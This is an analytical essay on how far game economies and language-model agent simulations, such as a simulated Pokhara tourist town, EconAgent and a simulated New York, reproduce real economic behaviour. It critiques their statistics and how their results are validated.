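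The players were 43 students at Indiana University, who did not know that there were two versions. The last digit of their Social Security number determined which one they played. Over a month, the 22 players in the cheap world bought 597 potions, or 27.14 each, and the 21 players in the expensive world bought 324, or 15.43 each. Doubling the price cut purchases per player by 43.1%.

The average player spent about 407 gold on potions in the cheap world and 463 in the expensive one, so doubling the price removed only about 14% more currency per player. This is a good target for a simulation, because simulated players who ignored prices would have spent twice as much in the expensive world.

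Castronova and colleagues report an elasticity of −0.431, meaning that a 1% rise in price cuts purchases by about 0.43%. A modeller should not use this number as a constant elasticity in a simulation, because it implies that doubling the price cuts purchases by only about 26%. The real fall when the price doubled was 43%, which requires a constant of about −0.81.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. The game's software recorded how many potions the merchants had left but not who bought them, so the researchers could not measure how much purchases varied between players. They assumed a standard deviation of half the average, which makes the difference between the two worlds clearly significant. In commercial games, a few players often buy far more than the rest. If the standard deviation equalled the average, the test statistic would drop from about 3.5 to 1.75, and chance could plausibly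 explain the result. All the players came from two courses on video games, and about nine in ten were men. The merchants also had fixed prices and plenty of stock, so the experiment tested only how buyers respond to prices and could not show how a market sets them.

### From games to other economies

Castronova, Dmitri Williams and others used EverQuest II's transaction logs to ask the same question about whole economies. According to USC Annenberg, the totals moved as economists would expect in the real world, but with much larger swings. The team attributed the rapid inflation on one server to an influx of money and changes in the population. They used the price of game currency on sites such as eBay to value one server's output at $11 to $14 per registered user per month, comparable to Liberia or Burundi at the time. Williams suggested that virtual economies might closely resemble frontier,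 developing or black-market economies.

The two studies support the claim that players buy less when prices rise and that prices can rise when a lot of money enters the economy, but they do not show that either response is the same size outside games. Castronova therefore goes further than the evidence in *Online Behavior is Real* when he sums them up by saying that economic behaviour in virtual environments matches real behaviour at both the micro and macro levels.

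A finding about players is most likely to carry over when the people, stakes and rules in the game are similar to those in the real economy. *Virtual World Experimentation* (2009) warns that users of virtual worlds may differ from ordinary populations in age or culture and so behave differently. The stakes also differ, since a player who runs out of health in Arden goes back to the start of the area, while a household that runs out of money may lose its home. A player can also leave the game's economy by closing the program, while few workers can leave theirs so easily.

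Differences in rules can matter just as much. *Price Dynamics in Virtual World Auctions* (2009) found that World of Warcraft players priced items consistently, but that the game's auctions differed so much from eBay's that the usual methods for analysing eBay were useless. A difference in rules can also make a finding more informative. Team Fortress 2 was designed for barter and had no official currency, yet *Aggregate Dynamics in a Large Virtual Economy* found that players came to use a few goods as money, and that some prices were rigid when stated in those goods. Such habits are less likely to be a product of one game's rules if they appear where the designers did not build them in.

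Findings from a game are much easier for a studio to use than for a government, because the studio wants to apply them to the same players a few months later. A government using a game to study its own sales tax could reasonably assume that people look for ways around a tax, but it would need its own data on how many do.

### A town run by language-model agents

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, September 2026) reports unusually careful intervention tests on language-model agents. The study placed 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, the tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 places of business on the real map. The agents work shifts, buy food and talk to one another, and some own businesses and can set prices and pay wages. A standard run lasts two simulated weeks.

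The researchers ran the simulation 98 times and kept 91 runs. They dropped six because one language model's faulty output kept halting them, and one because fewer tourists arrived than the minimum they had set in advance. In every run, money entered and left the town only through a tourist account and a government account, and a separate program confirmed that each agent's balance had changed by exactly the sum of its transactions. The researchers could therefore account for every rupee and see where money went after it entered the economy, and where it stopped.

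### Where the tourists' money stopped

One test compared runs with 0.5 tourists arriving per hour to runs with 6, using nine random seeds for each condition. The seed sets the chance events in a run.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrivals per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that made any sale | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
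| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | 1.2 |

Revenue rose because more businesses made sales and each of them sold more ($1.50 \times 3.07 \approx 4.6$). Wages barely changed, so their share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. Tourists spent 87,639 rupees in the quiet runs and 1,133,633 in the busy ones. The rest of the revenue was about 202,000 rupees in the quiet runs and 203,000 in the busy ones, so residents seem to have spent about the same amount in both.

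In a real town, busy restaurants would give their staff more hours, and the staff would spend some of the extra pay locally. The simulated owners rarely changed anything, and set a price only about 18 times per run out of roughly 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues do not know how much of this comes from the agents and how much from starting every run with a fixed menu. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift is busy, but they did not test this. The flat wage bill is stronger evidence of a fault than the unchanged prices, because a business with three times the trade normally needs more hours of work, while real restaurants seldom change their menus within two weeks.

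### Where the cash grant stopped

In another test, 20 of the 100 agents, chosen at random, received 5,000 rupees from the government after one day. The other 80 lived in the same town at the same time, so the two groups differed only by the grant and chance. Thirteen days later the recipients still held 96.7% of the money. Their purchases were only about 200 rupees higher than those of the other agents, a difference equal to 4% of the grant and not distinguishable from zero. Human households typically spend 20 to 50% of a windfall.

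This difference would badly distort a simulated policy. If people spend a share $c$ of any extra money, and whoever receives it does the same, a grant of 100 rupees leads in the end to extra spending of

$$100 \times \frac{c}{1-c}$$

That is about 4 rupees at a share of 4%, 25 rupees at 20% and 100 rupees at 50%. A government that tested a cash grant on these agents would wrongly conclude that the grant does almost nothing for local shops.

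Part of the gap may come from timing. One of the human studies that Regmi and colleagues cite, on the American tax rebates of 2001, measured spending over three months, while the simulated recipients had less than two weeks. Nobody tracked the effect of the grant in a longer simulation.

A studio could copy this test at little cost. It could pick 1,000 of its 100,000 players at random, too few to move market prices much, and give each of them 5,000 coins. The logs would show how much of the money they spend and how quickly. The studio could then give the same grant to 1% of its simulated players and compare the two spending curves week by week.

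### How the length of a run changed the answer

Regmi and colleagues also measured whether rich agents stayed rich, using the rank correlation between wealth at the start and end of a run. This correlation is 1 if every agent keeps its place in the wealth ranking and about 0 if the final ranking is unrelated to the first.

| Length of run | Number of runs | Rank correlation | Agents who moved to a different fifth of the ranking |
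| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% |

A researcher who stopped after two weeks, as most do, would report that wealth in the town hardly moved. The longer runs show slow but substantial movement, and every 12-week run had a lower correlation than every two-week run. Extrapolating from the short runs would have overstated the movement. If the correlation had kept shrinking by the same proportion every two weeks, it would have been about 0.80 after 12 weeks and 0.62 after 26, but the simulated correlations were higher. The 26-week result comes from a single run, so another could look quite different.

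A studio testing its auction tax should run its simulation for at least as long as the period it wants to forecast. Players may need weeks to find new trading partners outside the auction, so a two-week simulation could show steady sales and end just before they collapse.

### Swapping the model and removing the memory

Regmi and colleagues replaced their usual language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b and kept everything else the same. Every outcome they compared changed. Inequality rose by 5.8%, median wealth fell by 22.9%, and 62.4% more agents moved between fifths of the wealth ranking. Each outcome moved in the same direction in all nine matched pairs of runs. The probability of this happening by chance is $2/2^9$, which gives a p-value of 0.0039, the lowest possible with nine pairs.

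Some of this may have little to do with economic judgement. The new model's attempts to work, buy or pay failed about twice as often, and more of its replies hit the length limit. An agent that often fails to complete a purchase will end up with different wealth from one that succeeds, even if both tried to buy the same things.

Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any economic outcome. The test had only six matched pairs, which can produce a significant result only if all six move the same way, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Median wealth was 4.1% lower without memory, for example, but that difference may be due to chance. Memory may also matter less over two weeks than over six months.

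The study also tested only one town. The researchers ran nine seeds per condition instead of the planned 30, because they moved to running the models on their own machines and chose longer runs over more of them. They did not build the agents from records of real residents, and they compared the results with textbook expectations and research on other countries' households, not with Pokhara's businesses. The tests therefore show that money in this simulated town stops in implausible places, but not how much the town differs from the real one.

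### Checking only for familiar patterns

The town study's results contrast with those of *EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023), an influential early simulation of a national economy with language-model agents. Its 100 agents have ages and wages that follow American statistics, and the simulation covers 240 months. Each month GPT-3.5 sets how willing each agent is to work and what share of its money to spend. The program then raises prices and wages if demand exceeds the stock of goods and lowers them if it does not.

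The main evidence for EconAgent is that it reproduces the Phillips curve, which links high unemployment to low wage growth, and Okun's law, which links unemployment to growth. The simulated correlations were −0.619 for the Phillips curve and −0.918 for Okun's law. Older rule-based agents in the same environment produced a reversed Phillips curve.

The match with Okun's law is weak evidence about the agents, because the program almost guarantees it. Everyone who works produces the same amount, so real output is proportional to the number of people at work. If unemployment rises from 4% to 6%, output falls from 96 units to 94, or about 2%, regardless of why fewer agents are working. The Phillips curve depends more on behaviour, since it appears only if agents cut their spending when many of them are out of work. But the prompts also attribute the fall in wages to "deflation of the labor market",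 which may lead a model trained on economics textbooks to give the textbook response.

EconAgent tested an outside shock by adding a sentence to every prompt from March 2020 onward, saying that the American government had declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Simulated unemployment surged, as it did in reality. Li and colleagues say the numbers do not match the real ones exactly, and the agents still need more realistic responses to subtle changes in policy. The surge also has the wrong cause, because EconAgent does not simulate firms and its agents become unemployed only by choosing not to work. In 2020, millions of Americans lost their jobs because their employers closed or cut back. A government therefore could not use EconAgent to test a subsidy for employers who keep their staff.

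Later simulations in this line include EconAI, by Liu and colleagues. *Empowering Economic Simulation through Situation-Aware LLM-Driven Generative System* (Chen and Chen, 2026) moved closer to real data by scoring how well its simulation matches the volatility of real economic series and the timing of booms and recessions. The simulation identified 70.9% of turning points in yearly data and 42.5% in daily data. Replacing GPT-3.5 with DeepSeek-V3 or Grok-3 changed the volatility score by no more than one point. This doesn't necessarily contradict the town study, because two models can be equally far from the real figures and still produce different economies. The simulation also relies on the language model's knowledge of events such as the 2008 crisis, so the timing of some recessions may come from the model's training data.

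Other researchers have improved the starting data. *AgentEconomist* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated economy whose agents start from American household survey records and which researchers can use for policy experiments. In the evaluation, experts and language models rated the research ideas that the system helps to develop, but high ratings are weak evidence that the simulated households would respond to a policy as real ones do.

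### A simulated New York

Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, compared their agents with a real city. They simulated all 8.4 million people in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic, using census data for age, sex, income and household. Asking a language model about each person every week would have been far too expensive, so they grouped people with the same traits into "archetypes". They asked GPT-3.5 several times whether a person of each type would go to work, using about 400 questions for the whole city, and treated the share of yes answers as a probability. Each simulated person then decided at random with that probability.

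The simulated share of people in the labour force correlated better with official figures from December 2020 to March 2021 when the model's inputs included information about infections, and better still when they also included the federal payments of $600 per adult made during that period. Even so, the correlation was positive in only three of the city's five boroughs, and four months of labour statistics contain few independent observations.

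They also calibrated the simulation on data up to April 2021 and forecast unemployment for the next 80 weeks. The mean squared error was 24.6 for archetypes, 41.1 for agents with hand-written rules, and 57.0 for a sample of only 300 agents queried individually with the model. If the figures are in percentage points, a typical error was about 5 points for archetypes and 6.4 for the hand-written rules. Archetypes were clearly more accurate, but an error of 5 points is larger than the rise in unemployment in many recessions.

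| Simulation | Where the agents come from | Main comparison | Test of a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EconAgent | American age and wage statistics | Two textbook regularities | A sentence about COVID-19, matched in direction |
| Pokhara town | Invented residents on a real map | Typical human spending from a windfall | Random cash grants and a 12-fold difference in tourism |
| New York | Census data | Official labour-force and unemployment figures | Government payments, and virus waves that never happened |

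The town study isolates cause and effect but has no real town to compare with. The New York study compares its simulation with a real city, but many things changed there at once, so a better correlation cannot show that simulated people reacted to the payments as real people did.

Chopra and colleagues present archetypes as a way to address the Lucas critique, since agents can change their behaviour as circumstances change. To illustrate this, they simulated the Delta wave of COVID-19 as if it had come 30 weeks later. The agents, told that the pandemic had lasted longer, were less willing to stay at home, and the wave was larger. This result is plausible but can't be checked, because the later wave never happened. GPT-3.5's training data may also have included accounts of people growing tired of restrictions, and Chopra and colleagues list such contamination among their study's limits.

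A studio can avoid both problems with its next rule change. If it saves the simulation's forecast before announcing the 2% tax, the language model cannot have read about the result, and within a few weeks the studio can count from its logs how many sellers left.
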